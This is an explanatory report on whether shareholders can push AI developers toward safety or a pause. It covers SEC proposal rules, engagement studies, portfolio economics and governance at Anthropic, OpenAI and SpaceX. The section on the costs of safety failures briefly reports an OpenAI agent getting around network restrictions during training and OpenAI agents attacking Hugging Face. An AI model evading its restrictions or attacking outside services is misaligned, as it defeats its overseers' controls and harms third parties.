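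The SEC might win even if a court rejected its legal argument, because it claims its practical reasons are enough on their own. Opponents would then probably attack its economic analysis for putting a dollar value on the costs but not the benefits.

If the court upheld the decision on practical grounds alone, later commissioners could bring the rule back. But only Congress could restore it if the court found that the SEC had never had the authority to make it.

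In March 2026 the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and As You Sow sued the SEC over the staff's earlier withdrawal. They argue that the withdrawal unlawfully relieved companies of the burden of justifying exclusions, and that the SEC should have explained it properly and consulted the public first. The case is still pending. If they win, the ruling could affect how exclusions work while the rule exists, but it wouldn't stop the SEC from abolishing the rule.

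McRitchie urges Congress to hold hearings and, if the SEC goes ahead, to overturn the decision or put a right to file into law. He notes that even some supporters of abolition favour a federal statute. Congress can overturn a new regulation by a simple majority in each house, but President Trump is unlikely to sign the resolution because he appointed Atkins, so Congress would probably have to override his veto.

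### What investors could use instead

A company can keep accepting proposals voluntarily. Microsoft agreed with Chesser in September to keep its current ownership requirements through 2027. His group has made similar requests at Procter & Gamble and Oracle, according to Reuters. Procter & Gamble's board opposed the request, partly because the SEC hadn't yet published its plan.

The Microsoft agreement settles, for one year, who may file proposals. Reuters doesn't mention any promise by Microsoft to print every proposal from an eligible investor, so the company might still reject one because of its subject. Chesser hopes other companies will copy the agreement, but those that most want to avoid AI proposals have the least reason to.

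Some well-funded investors got results in 2026 by suing companies that excluded their proposals. DiNapoli's pension fund won a court order requiring BJ's Wholesale Club, a retailer, to print a proposal on deforestation, and later withdrew the proposal. Axon, which makes police equipment, settled a suit by agreeing to disclose its political spending. But a judge let the health insurer UnitedHealth leave out a request for a report on its acquisitions because he considered the request too broad. None of the six suits that year concerned AI. Once the rule was gone, investors could no longer sue a company for breaking it, though they might sue on other grounds. *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (Corso, 2026) reports that several commenters told the SEC that abolition could increase shareholder litigation.

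Investors can also vote against the directors responsible for excluding a proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026) reported that in April 2026 SOC Investment Group, Oxfam America and three other groups urged Amazon's shareholders to vote against four directors, whom they accused of improperly keeping proposals off the ballot. All four, including the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng, were current or former members of the committee that handles board nominations and governance. A&O Shearman found that during that season the proxy advisers didn't widely recommend votes against companies that had excluded proposals.

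Without the rule, a filer's closest substitute would be to run its own campaign for votes. It would have to comply with the company's bylaws, prepare its own proxy materials and send them to shareholders. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Expand Discretionary Voting Authority* (2026) describes abolition as "just an end to relatively easy and costless shareholder proposals". A large pension fund might be able to afford a campaign that a congregation of nuns could not.

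Filers can make such a campaign more effective by listing the company's own director candidates on their card beside the proposal, which they have been able to do since the SEC changed its rules on contested elections. Shareholders who want to vote on everything then have a reason to use the filer's card. The SEC's plan would still allow this tactic, and Mondaq suggests that a company facing a popular proposal might still print it to keep shareholders from switching cards.

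Threatening a campaign can be enough to get a company to print a proposal. After BJ's moved to exclude Trillium Asset Management's proposal on greenhouse gas emissions, Trillium announced that it would use the company's bylaws to raise it anyway, along with several governance proposals. BJ's agreed to print the emissions proposal, which Trillium later withdrew. The threat would be less effective under the SEC's plan, because BJ's could leave the proposal off its own proxy card and still vote against it with most of the shares for which it collected proxies.

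## When have shareholders changed what a company does?

Shareholders have often persuaded companies to publish information or adopt policies, and a few campaigns have made companies spend money to reduce harm. There is little evidence that shareholders have made a large company give up a profitable line of business because it harmed other people.

A company can respond to shareholders at three levels:

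- disclosure, when it publishes information,
- policy, when it adopts a rule, a target or a new duty for its board, and
- costly conduct, when it spends money or gives up sales to reduce harm.

A company can respond at one level without moving to the next. A steelmaker can report its emissions without cutting them, or promise to cut them and miss the target. Costly conduct ranges from fitting filters on a chimney to closing the plant. At Microsoft, shareholders mostly got disclosure, and journalists did more than investors to end some of the company's services to the Israeli military.

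### What private talks achieve

*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2012) analyses a large asset manager's records of its private talks with American companies between 1999 and 2009. The records cover 613 companies and 2,152 sequences of letters, calls and meetings, each about a single issue. The manager succeeded in 18 per cent of these sequences, on average after two or three contacts and about a year and a half. A summary of the paper's final version, also titled *Active Ownership* (Karakaş, 2015), gives success rates of 13 per cent on environmental and social issues and 24 per cent on corporate governance.

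Success meant the manager had recorded a "milestone". In one example a technology company announced environmental commitments, in another a company published a sustainability report, and in a third a founder promised to address human rights problems. All three are disclosures or policies. The records don't show how much the companies later spent on keeping their promises.

When talks succeeded, companies' shares beat those of similar-sized companies by 7.1 per cent over the year after first contact. Shares didn't react to unsuccessful talks. This doesn't show that giving in to investors raises returns, because managers may have agreed only to changes they expected to be profitable. Dimson and colleagues tested that explanation by checking whether better-governed companies, which they assumed would choose projects more wisely, had higher returns. They found no link, but the test is indirect.

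The higher success rate on governance is consistent with the results of earlier shareholder campaigns. In 2022 the SEC credited such campaigns with helping to shape yearly director elections, majority voting and proxy access, according to the *Petition Regarding Amendments to Rule 14a-8*. Proxy access lets long-term shareholders list their own candidates for director in the company's proxy statement. These changes gave shareholders more power but cost the companies little money.

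### Do companies keep their promises?

Companies mostly keep the promises they make to get a proposal withdrawn. In *From Commitment to Implementation*, Berridge and Gerson (2024) of Ceres, a non-profit that helps investors press companies on sustainability, followed up on 66 climate-related promises from 2021 and 18 proposals that won a majority that year.

| Outcome after three years | Promises made for a withdrawal (%) | Proposals that won a majority (%) |
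|---|---|---|
| Fully or mostly carried out | 73 | 61 |
| Partly carried out | 23 | 33 |
| Not carried out | 3 | 6 |

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these companies would have acted anyway. A company might readily promise something it already planned.

Companies carried out seven of the majority-backed proposals only partly or not at all, and five of these concerned indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers or from customers using the product. An oil company can cut leaks from its wells without selling less oil, but it can hardly cut its customers' emissions without changing what it sells. Keeping one of the two broken promises would also have meant turning away business. Bank of America said it would stop financing fossil fuel development in the Arctic but later replaced the restriction with "enhanced due diligence".

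Even when a company keeps a policy, it may have little effect. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) compared companies that adopted long-term net zero commitments with similar companies, and found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. The cuts may come later, since most of these targets are decades away. When a majority of shareholders at the food company Bunge backed a 2021 proposal against turning wild land into farmland, Bunge promised to remove such land from its supply chain by 2025. But according to PRI, investors worried about what its policy still allowed.

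Investors are now reaching fewer of these deals. Filers had withdrawn 54 environmental and social proposals by the end of June 2026, compared with 132 a year earlier. Mishra attributes the drop mainly to investors filing fewer proposals.

Other researchers compare proposals that barely pass with ones that barely fail. A company where a proposal wins 51 per cent is probably much like one where it wins 49 per cent, so the vote's result may explain later differences between them. *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, by Caroline Flammer, found that share prices and accounting results improved after proposals on social responsibility narrowly passed.

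*Does CSR Improve Financial Performance?* (Berkovitch, King and Valentini, 2026) re-examined that result and two later ones over a longer period, using each company's own rules for counting votes. It found no consistent effect on share prices, which in any case don't measure whether a company treated anyone better. This result deserves more weight, because so few proposals get close to 50 per cent of the vote that a handful of companies could have produced the earlier findings.

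### Large coalitions and responsible funds

Having more investors ask for the same thing doesn't seem to produce much more change. Climate Action 100+, the largest investor coalition on climate change, had more than 700 members by 2023. Together, its members owned an average of 19.5 per cent of each company they targeted. *Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?* (Hastreiter, 2025) compared the targeted companies with other large polluters in the same industries and found no effect on climate disclosure or on emissions per unit of output. It also found no sign that the coalition achieved more where its members owned a larger share.

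Hastreiter found that targeted companies set more ambitious goals for the medium and long term, but not for the short term. Even this change may not have been caused by the coalition. It chose its first 100 companies by the size of their emissions, which left little room to favour those that were about to improve. But most of the effect comes from 61 companies that it added later without publishing clear criteria, and it may have picked some that were already planning new goals.

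Climate Action 100+ (2026) says that companies under long-term pressure from several investors "are advancing faster on emissions goals". Other researchers have also found that the targeted companies reduced their emissions relative to revenue. Hastreiter objects that this ratio can fall just because oil prices rise, and that it leaves out emissions from the products companies sell. His comparison is more convincing, although it can't rule out small effects.

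Funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible seem to have even less influence. In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) used the ratings of one to five stars that the research firm Morningstar gives funds. Two funds with almost identical returns can fall on either side of a cut-off by luck. Responsible funds just above a cut-off ended up with about 23 per cent more money to invest than similar funds with one star fewer. Because luck decided which companies received the extra investment, that investment probably caused any later change in them.

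Heath and colleagues checked 18 measures of pollution, workplace safety, employee satisfaction and board diversity between 2010 and 2019. After adjusting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant change in any of them. Funds that claimed to press companies for improvements did no better than other funds. Extra money invested in the funds also didn't lead to more environmental or social proposals, even though small funds can afford to file them.

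This is good evidence that buying a little more of a company doesn't change what it does. It is weaker evidence about determined campaigns, because responsible funds owned only 0.27 per cent of the average company. The study could also have missed modest improvements, since it could reliably detect only changes of about 18 per cent or more in total emissions.

### New York's pension funds and toxic chemicals

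The best evidence that investors can change costly conduct comes from a campaign by New York City's pension funds, which other large investors joined, including California's two biggest public pension funds. It asked companies for proxy access and targeted some of them because of their environmental records. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) compared those companies' plants with those of similar companies in the same industries.

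Plants owned by the targeted companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals by 15 per cent on average. Air monitors within two miles of the plants also recorded less pollution. The companies bought equipment, changed their processes and installed systems to prevent spills and leaks. These measures reduced profits, and share prices fell when most investors learned of the campaign.

The evidence that the campaign reduced pollution is fairly strong. Pollution at the two groups of plants had followed similar trends before the campaign, and companies that the pension funds targeted for other reasons didn't reduce their pollution. Some companies told investors they considered the campaign a credible threat. But the pension funds chose their targets, so the result may not apply to companies that would have been harder to persuade.

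Naaraayanan and colleagues checked whether pollution fell because the plants were producing less, and found that they produced as much as before. The pension funds therefore made companies pay for cleaner production rather than reduce output.

### Amazon and police use of facial recognition

Amazon's Rekognition software can match a face in a photograph against a database. By 2018 Amazon was selling it to American police forces. Civil liberties groups, researchers and some of Amazon's own employees warned that it could misidentify people, especially those with darker skin, and help the police track them.

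In May 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about its facial recognition software. One would have stopped sales to governments unless the board concluded that the software didn't contribute to rights violations, and it won 2.4 per cent of the vote. The other asked for an independent study and won 27.5 per cent. Amazon kept selling to the police, and in May 2020 shareholders rejected further proposals on customers' use of its technology.

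Two weeks after that meeting, on 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd on 25 May, protests had spread across the country, and IBM had just said it was leaving the facial recognition business. Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. It didn't mention shareholders in its short statement. In 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely.

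The votes weren't enough on their own, since Amazon ignored them for a year and then changed course within weeks of Floyd's murder. The votes may have helped by making directors defend the sales repeatedly, so that a pause was already a familiar idea when the protests began, but no public evidence shows that this influenced the decision.

Amazon's pause on police use of its Rekognition software probably cost the company very little. One of its best-known police customers, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had been paying only a few dollars a month. The pause also had limits. In early 2024, the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that used Rekognition. Shareholders were still asking for an outside study of the software in 2023.

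### Exxon after Engine No. 1

Engine No. 1, a small new investment firm, owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil when it challenged the company's board. It argued that Exxon had earned poor returns and wasn't preparing for a world that used less oil. In May 2021 shareholders elected three of its candidates to the 12-member board. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each voted for at least some of them. The vote was binding, unlike a vote on an advisory proposal.

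Exxon then changed its policy, setting a goal in January 2022 of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. The goal doesn't cover emissions from the fuel its customers burn.

But Exxon also produced more oil and gas. Its capital spending rose from about $17 billion in 2021 to about $28 billion in 2024. Its output rose from 3.7 million to 4.3 million barrels a day, counting gas as the equivalent amount of oil. Much of the increase came from its purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a shale producer, for about $60 billion. In late 2024 Exxon said it planned to produce 5.4 million barrels a day by 2030.

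Exxon might have grown even faster under the old board. Its spending in 2021 was unusually low because of the pandemic, and oil prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But half of Engine No. 1's original case was that shareholders deserved better returns. Higher output served that aim, which conflicted with cutting production once oil became more profitable.

The new directors didn't make Exxon more welcoming to climate proposals either. In 2024 the company sued Arjuna Capital and the Dutch campaign group Follow This to keep one off the ballot. Neither filed an environmental proposal the next year, according to Follow This.

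### General Motors, Mobil and South Africa

Campaigners often cite apartheid South Africa as proof that investors can make companies abandon a business. Churches, universities and public pension funds filed proposals asking American companies to leave the country, and some sold their shares in companies that stayed. Many companies left in the 1980s.

It is hard to say how much shareholders changed what General Motors did in South Africa. In 1971 the Episcopal Church asked GM's shareholders to vote for withdrawing from the country, and the proposal won little more than 1 per cent of the vote. Leon Sullivan, GM's first African-American director, supported it. He later wrote a code of conduct for American companies operating in South Africa, which GM signed. GM stayed in the country for 15 years after the vote.

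In October 1986 GM announced that it would sell its South African business to local managers. It cited the business's several years of losses and the slow pace of political reform. The new owners kept building GM's models under licence. In 1997, after apartheid ended, GM bought a large stake in the company.

Mobil is a better test, because its South African business was still making money. It resisted calls to leave until 1989, when it sold the business and blamed a change in American tax law that had sharply increased the tax on profits earned in South Africa.

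Companies faced many other pressures in those years. Chase Manhattan stopped renewing loans to South African borrowers in 1985, which helped set off a debt crisis. Congress imposed sanctions in 1986, and some American cities refused to buy from companies that stayed. Shareholders had helped build the movement behind these measures, so they may have had a large influence through politics. But neither company's departure shows that investors could have forced it to give up profits without help from the law.

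### How far does this apply to AI?

These cases suggest that an AI developer would be much more willing to pay for safeguards than to hold back a profitable model. Investors could ask it to hire more safety staff, test its models for longer or protect them better from theft. Like the equipment at the chemical plants, these measures would cost money but leave the main business intact. Asking the developer to stop training more capable models would limit its main business, much like asking Exxon to pump less oil.

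Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. American plants must report their releases of each toxic chemical to the government, so New York's pension funds could see whether companies had improved. Investors have no comparable figures for how well a developer controls its models, and they could mistake a longer safety report for safer conduct.

Dimson and colleagues found that companies were more likely to agree to investors' requests if they spent less on research and capital projects and held more cash. The leading AI developers spend enormous sums on research and data centres. The finding is only a correlation in old data, but it suggests that these developers would be harder to persuade than the average company.

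American shale oil is the strongest example of investors restraining growth. Shale companies had spent heavily on drilling for years and earned poor returns, so their shareholders began to demand dividends and share buybacks instead. In March 2022, with oil prices high, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked oil executives why listed producers weren't growing faster. The most common answer, given by 59 per cent, was that investors wanted companies to limit their spending. Executives may find it convenient to blame investors, but the companies had faced years of complaints about wasted money.

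AI investors could impose similar restraint if they decided that data centres and larger models were losing money. SOC Investment Group took an early step in that direction by questioning the return on AI spending. But investors' decisions would depend on profit rather than safety, so they might stop a developer from training a harmless model that nobody would buy and press it to release a dangerous one that customers wanted.

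A temporary delay would be easier to win than a permanent exit. A developer that holds a model back for three months still owns it and can sell it later, whereas GM had to give up its factories. The cost of a delay would depend largely on competitors, because customers who switched to another company's model might not come back.

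## Would slower AI development pay for a diversified investor?

Slower AI development could financially benefit an investor who owns shares across the whole market, but only if it made a market-wide disaster noticeably less likely without causing a large, lasting fall in share prices. A pause by all the leading developers would reduce the risk more than a pause by one, but it would also shock the stock market more.

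### Why owning everything changes the calculation

An investor who owns shares in only one AI developer can profit when it takes risks at other companies' expense. An index fund owns shares in those other companies too. If an AI system disabled a payment network, the fund would lose money on its shares in banks, shops and airlines, regardless of what it had earned from the developer.

*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon 2022) bases this argument on standard investment theory. A failed product or a dishonest executive hurts one company, and across thousands of holdings such losses mostly cancel out. A financial crisis hurts nearly all companies at once, so diversifying doesn't help. Gordon concludes that fund managers serve their clients better by reducing market-wide risks than by improving companies one at a time. The paper's main examples are climate change, financial instability and social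 instability, but a severe AI accident would also be a market-wide risk.

*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2019) argues that a majority of outside shareholders may sometimes steer a company away from maximum profit. That makes financial sense when they would lose less on that company than they would gain on the rest of their shares. Lamb, co-founder of Arjuna Capital, which has filed AI proposals, wrote in *Can't We All Just Get Along?* (2021) that Condon's article deserved serious attention.

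The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offer a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on owning the whole market. They argue that companies should pursue what their shareholders want, which may include things other than money. Suppose a company earns $1 million by causing $5 million of damage. Shareholders who dislike the damage can't repair it with their dividends, so they would be better off if the company didn't cause it. Dividends couldn't repair an AI catastrophe either, and some savers would presumably accept a smaller pension to lower their risk of dying in one.

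### An invented example

Suppose a pause costs AI developers C in lost profit but lowers by p the probability of a disaster that would cost the whole market L. A fund that owns the same share of every company bears that share of the cost and receives the same share of the benefit. Whatever its size, the fund gains on average if p times L is greater than C.

The numbers in this example are invented. The disaster would cost $50 trillion. The pause lowers its probability by half a percentage point, say from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and costs developers $100 billion.

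| Case | Average benefit ($ billion) | Cost ($ billion) | Result ($ billion) | Cut in risk needed to break even, before any offset by rivals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pause works fully | 250 | 100 | +150 | 0.2 |
| Rivals continue, and a fifth of the risk reduction remains | 50 | 100 | −50 | 1.0 |
| The pause works fully, but AI-related shares lose $2 trillion | 250 | 2,100 | −1,850 | 4.2 |

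If one developer is worth $2 trillion and the disaster would wipe it out, a pause that cuts the probability of disaster by half a percentage point is worth $10 billion to its shareholders. Investors who own only that company would reject the pause if it cost the company more than $10 billion, whereas the owner of the whole market would accept a total cost of up to $250 billion.

The third case is probably too pessimistic. Share prices may recover, and Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026) describes permanent loss as the most relevant financial risk for a long-term investor. Some of the fall might also be a transfer between companies the fund owns, for instance if chipmakers lost sales because cloud companies spent less. A fall in share prices would already reflect some of the developers' lost profit, so adding the two counts part of the loss twice.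 Even so, the fund would lose overall if just $150 billion of the $2 trillion were an additional, permanent loss.

The least certain number is p, because nobody can measure whether a pause lowers the probability of disaster from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. If developers wasted the time, a pause would only postpone the danger. A cautious investor might still pay more than $250 billion to avoid a small chance of ruin.

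Fisch (2020) questions whether reducing market-wide risk benefits investors, since they already earn higher returns for bearing it. This is a good objection to measures that only make returns steadier. It is weaker here because, in the first case, the pause both reduces risk and raises the average result by $150 billion.

In *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, Rose (2024) doubts that this kind of pressure from fund managers would produce a net gain in practice, and points out that diversified investors have other tools. For example, they could support a law that applied to every developer.

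### One company pausing alone

A company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals. Its shareholders bear that loss, but an index fund recovers part of it if the customers move to Alphabet or Microsoft. It recovers nothing directly if they move to OpenAI, which is private. An index fund's managers can therefore worry less about a lone pause than the company's executives, who often have much of their wealth in its shares.

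The fund also has less to gain if only one company pauses, because a rival may soon build a similar model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, with Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind. A pause much longer than these gaps could put a less careful company in the lead and increase the risk.

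Investors face a similar problem with farm antibiotics, whose overuse threatens public health. According to ImpactAlpha's *Chasing alpha is fine*, a food company that reduced its antibiotic use alone would put itself at a disadvantage or even fail. A dozen investors with $7 trillion between them therefore prepared to press companies across the meat supply chain.

A coordinated pause would keep much more of the benefit, since customers couldn't switch to a newer model elsewhere. But it would have to include OpenAI and the Chinese developers, over which public shareholders have little influence. It could also raise antitrust problems, since a pause arranged by common owners would resemble the cut in coal output at issue in the Texas suit against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Gordon replies that reducing market-wide risk benefits investors by preventing harm to workers and consumers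 as well. That distinguishes a safety pause from price fixing in principle, but a court might still object if the pause kept prices high.

### Why fund managers may not act

Even if a pause would pay for their clients, fund managers may not push for one. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) concludes that we should expect little from index funds in fighting climate change out of self-interest. Tallarita's reasons mostly apply to AI too.

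Most companies worldwide are private or have a controlling shareholder, so index funds can't decide what they do. The same is true of most leading AI developers, with Microsoft and Amazon as the main exceptions.

Index funds also bear only a fraction of the harm that climate change does to society. The same would be true of an AI disaster, since a fund's accounts would include lost profits but not the deaths of people who owned no shares. The example above therefore understates how much a pause would be worth to the public.

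An asset management firm may run dozens of funds with conflicting interests. A fund that holds the whole market might gain from a pause, while a technology fund run by the same firm would bear a much larger cost relative to its size. The firm has a fiduciary duty to both, which is a legal duty to act in the interests of the people whose money it manages. Tallarita's *Fiduciary Deadlock* illustrates this conflict with a hypothetical cut in Exxon's emissions. Company directors face a similar conflict because some of their shareholders own the whole market and others own little besides that company.

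A Delaware court has declined to force directors to run a company for the benefit of fully diversified investors. According to *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), directors may still consider those investors' interests, because the business judgment rule generally keeps courts from second-guessing directors who act in good faith. The court also outlined ways for a company to adopt a binding duty to diversified investors. A board therefore has some legal room to pause AI development, but shareholders can't use this argument to force it to.

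Gordon (2023) argues that if directors may accommodate a controlling owner, they may also accommodate diversified owners. Gordon cites an old case in which the oil company Sinclair, the majority owner of a profitable subsidiary, had it pay large dividends, which left the subsidiary short of cash for its own opportunities. One difference is that the subsidiary's other shareholders received their portion of the dividends, whereas an employee whose savings are all in one AI developer would bear the cost of a pause and get little of the financial benefit.

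Fund managers also have little financial incentive of their own to push for a pause. If a manager holds 5 per cent of the market in the invented example and the pause works fully, its clients gain $7.5 billion. At a fee of 0.05 per cent a year, the manager's income rises by less than $4 million a year. A long campaign and the political trouble that followed could easily cost more than that. Managers whose clients judge them on this year's returns have even less reason to accept a certain loss now to avoid a disaster that will probably never happen.

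### Disasters too large for a price

Share prices are a poor guide to the worst AI risks. Investors who expect a recession can profit by selling shares beforehand, which pushes prices down, but they can't profit from correctly predicting human extinction. Prices may therefore hardly reflect that danger, even if some investors take it seriously.

Large funds also leave such events out of their published planning. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* says that the fund chooses scenarios by probability and severity, and leaves out some that would be catastrophic but are very unlikely. A practical reason for this is that no change in the portfolio would help. In *The Finance Speech*, Tangen (2026) said that nuclear war or biological terrorism would make the Norwegian fund "worthless to us", then turned to financial crises as the more likely danger.

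A fund can't lose more than everything it owns, so L has a maximum however many people die. In a purely financial calculation, the collapse of the economy and the end of humanity are therefore roughly the same loss. Hart and Zingales' argument avoids this problem because it also counts what shareholders care about besides money.

### How much of the market depends on AI

A diversified investor now owns a great deal of AI, which raises the potential cost of slower development. Optimism about AI was the main reason shares rose in the year to September 2026, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). Norges Bank says that many of the largest companies in its benchmark index depend on the same few things, including the return on AI infrastructure, American technology regulation and access to advanced chips. No single percentage measures this exposure, because investors also expect AI to raise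 profits at companies outside the technology sector.

The Norwegian fund estimates that it would lose 35 per cent of its value in an "AI correction", a scenario in which spending on AI fails to make the economy more productive. Its shares would fall by 53 per cent and its bonds would gain 10 per cent. A similar test a year earlier put the fund's loss at 18 per cent. Norges Bank Investment Management made the newer scenario more severe because the market had become more concentrated and AI spending had grown.

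The scenario concerns disappointing technology, but a long pause could cause similar losses if investors decided the expected profits weren't coming. If a pause raised the probability of a 35 per cent fall by one percentage point, a fund worth $2.3 trillion would lose about $8 billion more on average. To offset that, the pause would have to lower the probability of losing the entire fund by 0.35 percentage points. A pause could also reduce losses by stopping companies from building data centres that never pay for themselves.

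Norges Bank advises against capping the fund's holdings in particular companies or sectors. It says concentration risk "must be accepted" in an index weighted by market value. Since the fund intends to keep this exposure, it has a strong interest in how AI companies behave, but also in the profits they are expected to make.

### How share prices responded in 2026

When AI leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, investors moved money between technology companies more than they took it out of the sector. Amodei published his proposal on Saturday 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and others supported it. On Monday Nvidia fell 3.3 per cent and AMD 4 per cent, but the Nasdaq lost only 0.5 per cent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

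Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose 1 to 2 per cent that morning. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained that if progress slowed, the cloud companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had. An index fund owns shares in both the cloud companies and Nvidia, which would lose the orders.

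The fall was also brief. Chip stocks recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Investors may have stayed calm because they didn't believe a slowdown would happen. Luria noted that no developer had announced a moratorium, and Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that there wouldn't be "a material slowdown" (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). The episode is therefore weak evidence of how markets would react to a real slowdown. Rising oil prices and interest rates were also worrying investors that day.

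The market reacted far more strongly on 5 November, after the midterm elections. *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) attributes the sell-off to fears that newly elected Democratic governors would pause data-centre construction. The Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4 per cent and lost about $2.3 trillion in value, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The $2 trillion loss in the invented example is therefore realistic, at least for a short time.

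This time Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet fell too, by 2 to 4 per cent. Perhaps investors preferred a slowdown that companies could choose and reverse over one imposed by law. But the elections may not have caused the whole fall. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that investors were also questioning AI valuations. An index of smaller companies fell 4.4 per cent, as much as the S&P 500, according to AP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/5/2026* (2026).

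Anthropic showed modest restraint on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

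Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) argues that a six-week delay could please shareholders. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27 per cent of which went on serving paying customers. The rest paid for training, research and free users, among other things. Slower development could let the company earn more from the models it already has. But the saving may be small, because the delay would mostly postpone training costs, and research and free users would still need computing power.

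Days before the announcement, Anthropic's shares were already well below their $83 offer price amid worries about the cost of AI, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. In such a market, shareholders may accept a delay that reduces spending more readily than they would in a boom.

If share prices fall after a developer pauses, investors may expect profits to arrive later, but they may also have concluded that the developer thinks its technology is more dangerous than they had assumed. In that case, part of the fall reflects the danger rather than the pause, so even a clear fall wouldn't prove that the pause was bad for investors.

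### What a safety failure costs

The best financial argument for caution may be that accidents are expensive for AI companies themselves. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training, and the company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *KI-Euphorie bekommt Dämpfer* reports that Meta's shares fell about 3 per cent and Intel's nearly 4 per cent before the market opened. Investors learned of the incident and the pause together, so we can't tell from the share prices which worried them more.

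It was OpenAI's second training pause in less than three months. The first lasted two weeks and came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer that skimps on safety to save time can therefore lose that time anyway to unplanned pauses.

Accidents could also lead to stricter laws, which would affect careful developers too. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) reports that some investors said guardrails could ultimately benefit the AI sector. If the November sell-off reflected fear of limits on data centres, public hostility can already cost AI shareholders a great deal. Safer models might not have prevented the sell-off, though, since many opponents of data centres probably care more about electricity bills than about rogue agents.

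This argument is strongest for accidents that a company can survive and pay for. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the owners of a $2 trillion developer would bear at most 4 per cent of a $50 trillion disaster. Self-interest gives them good reason to prevent another Hugging Face attack, but much less reason, relative to the harm, to prevent a catastrophe.

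## How could investors help an AI developer keep a promise to pause?

Investors could help a developer keep a promise to pause by having outsiders check whether it does, and by making sure executives don't lose their jobs or bonuses for stopping. Neither step would force a company to pause. They would have some effect at Microsoft or Amazon, where outside shareholders can in principle win a vote, but much less at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both held back training in 2026, because public investors have little or no say there.

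Vague promises are hard to enforce. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He added that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The pledge doesn't specify a test result or event that would trigger a pause, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

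### Outsiders' rights at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX, owner of xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed? | Since November 2026 | No | Since June 2026 |
| Who controls the vote? | Founders hold 50.1 per cent on general matters, and a trust elects most directors | No public shareholders | Elon Musk, with about 85 per cent before the listing |
| Can public shareholders file a proposal? | Yes, under the federal rule, after a year's ownership | No | The bylaws set strict conditions |

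Anthropic's structure protects a pause from shareholders who oppose it, but it also stops shareholders worried about AI risk from demanding one. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on shareholder proposals and on the directors whom the trust doesn't choose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders couldn't replace the whole board in one year. Buyers in the offering will probably have to wait until the 2028 meeting to put a proposal to a vote.

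The law also gives Anthropic's directors room to pause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the company warned buyers that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of that purpose, even if doing so reduced near-term shareholder value. Investors who bought after that warning would struggle to argue that a pause surprised them.

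None of this commits Anthropic to restraint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A month later Anthropic did delay training unilaterally, but only by about six weeks.

SpaceX gives outside shareholders even less influence. To file a proposal, a shareholder must hold at least 3 per cent of the voting shares for six months and solicit holders of at least 67 per cent of the votes, according to the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). At SpaceX's offer price, 3 per cent of the company was worth about $53 billion, roughly the size of the Norwegian fund's stake in Microsoft. Accounts of the Texas law behind these bylaws also mention a $1 million holding.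 If that is enough at SpaceX, many funds would qualify, but each would still have to prepare its own materials and ask for Musk's vote, because all the other shareholders together hold far less than 67 per cent of the votes.

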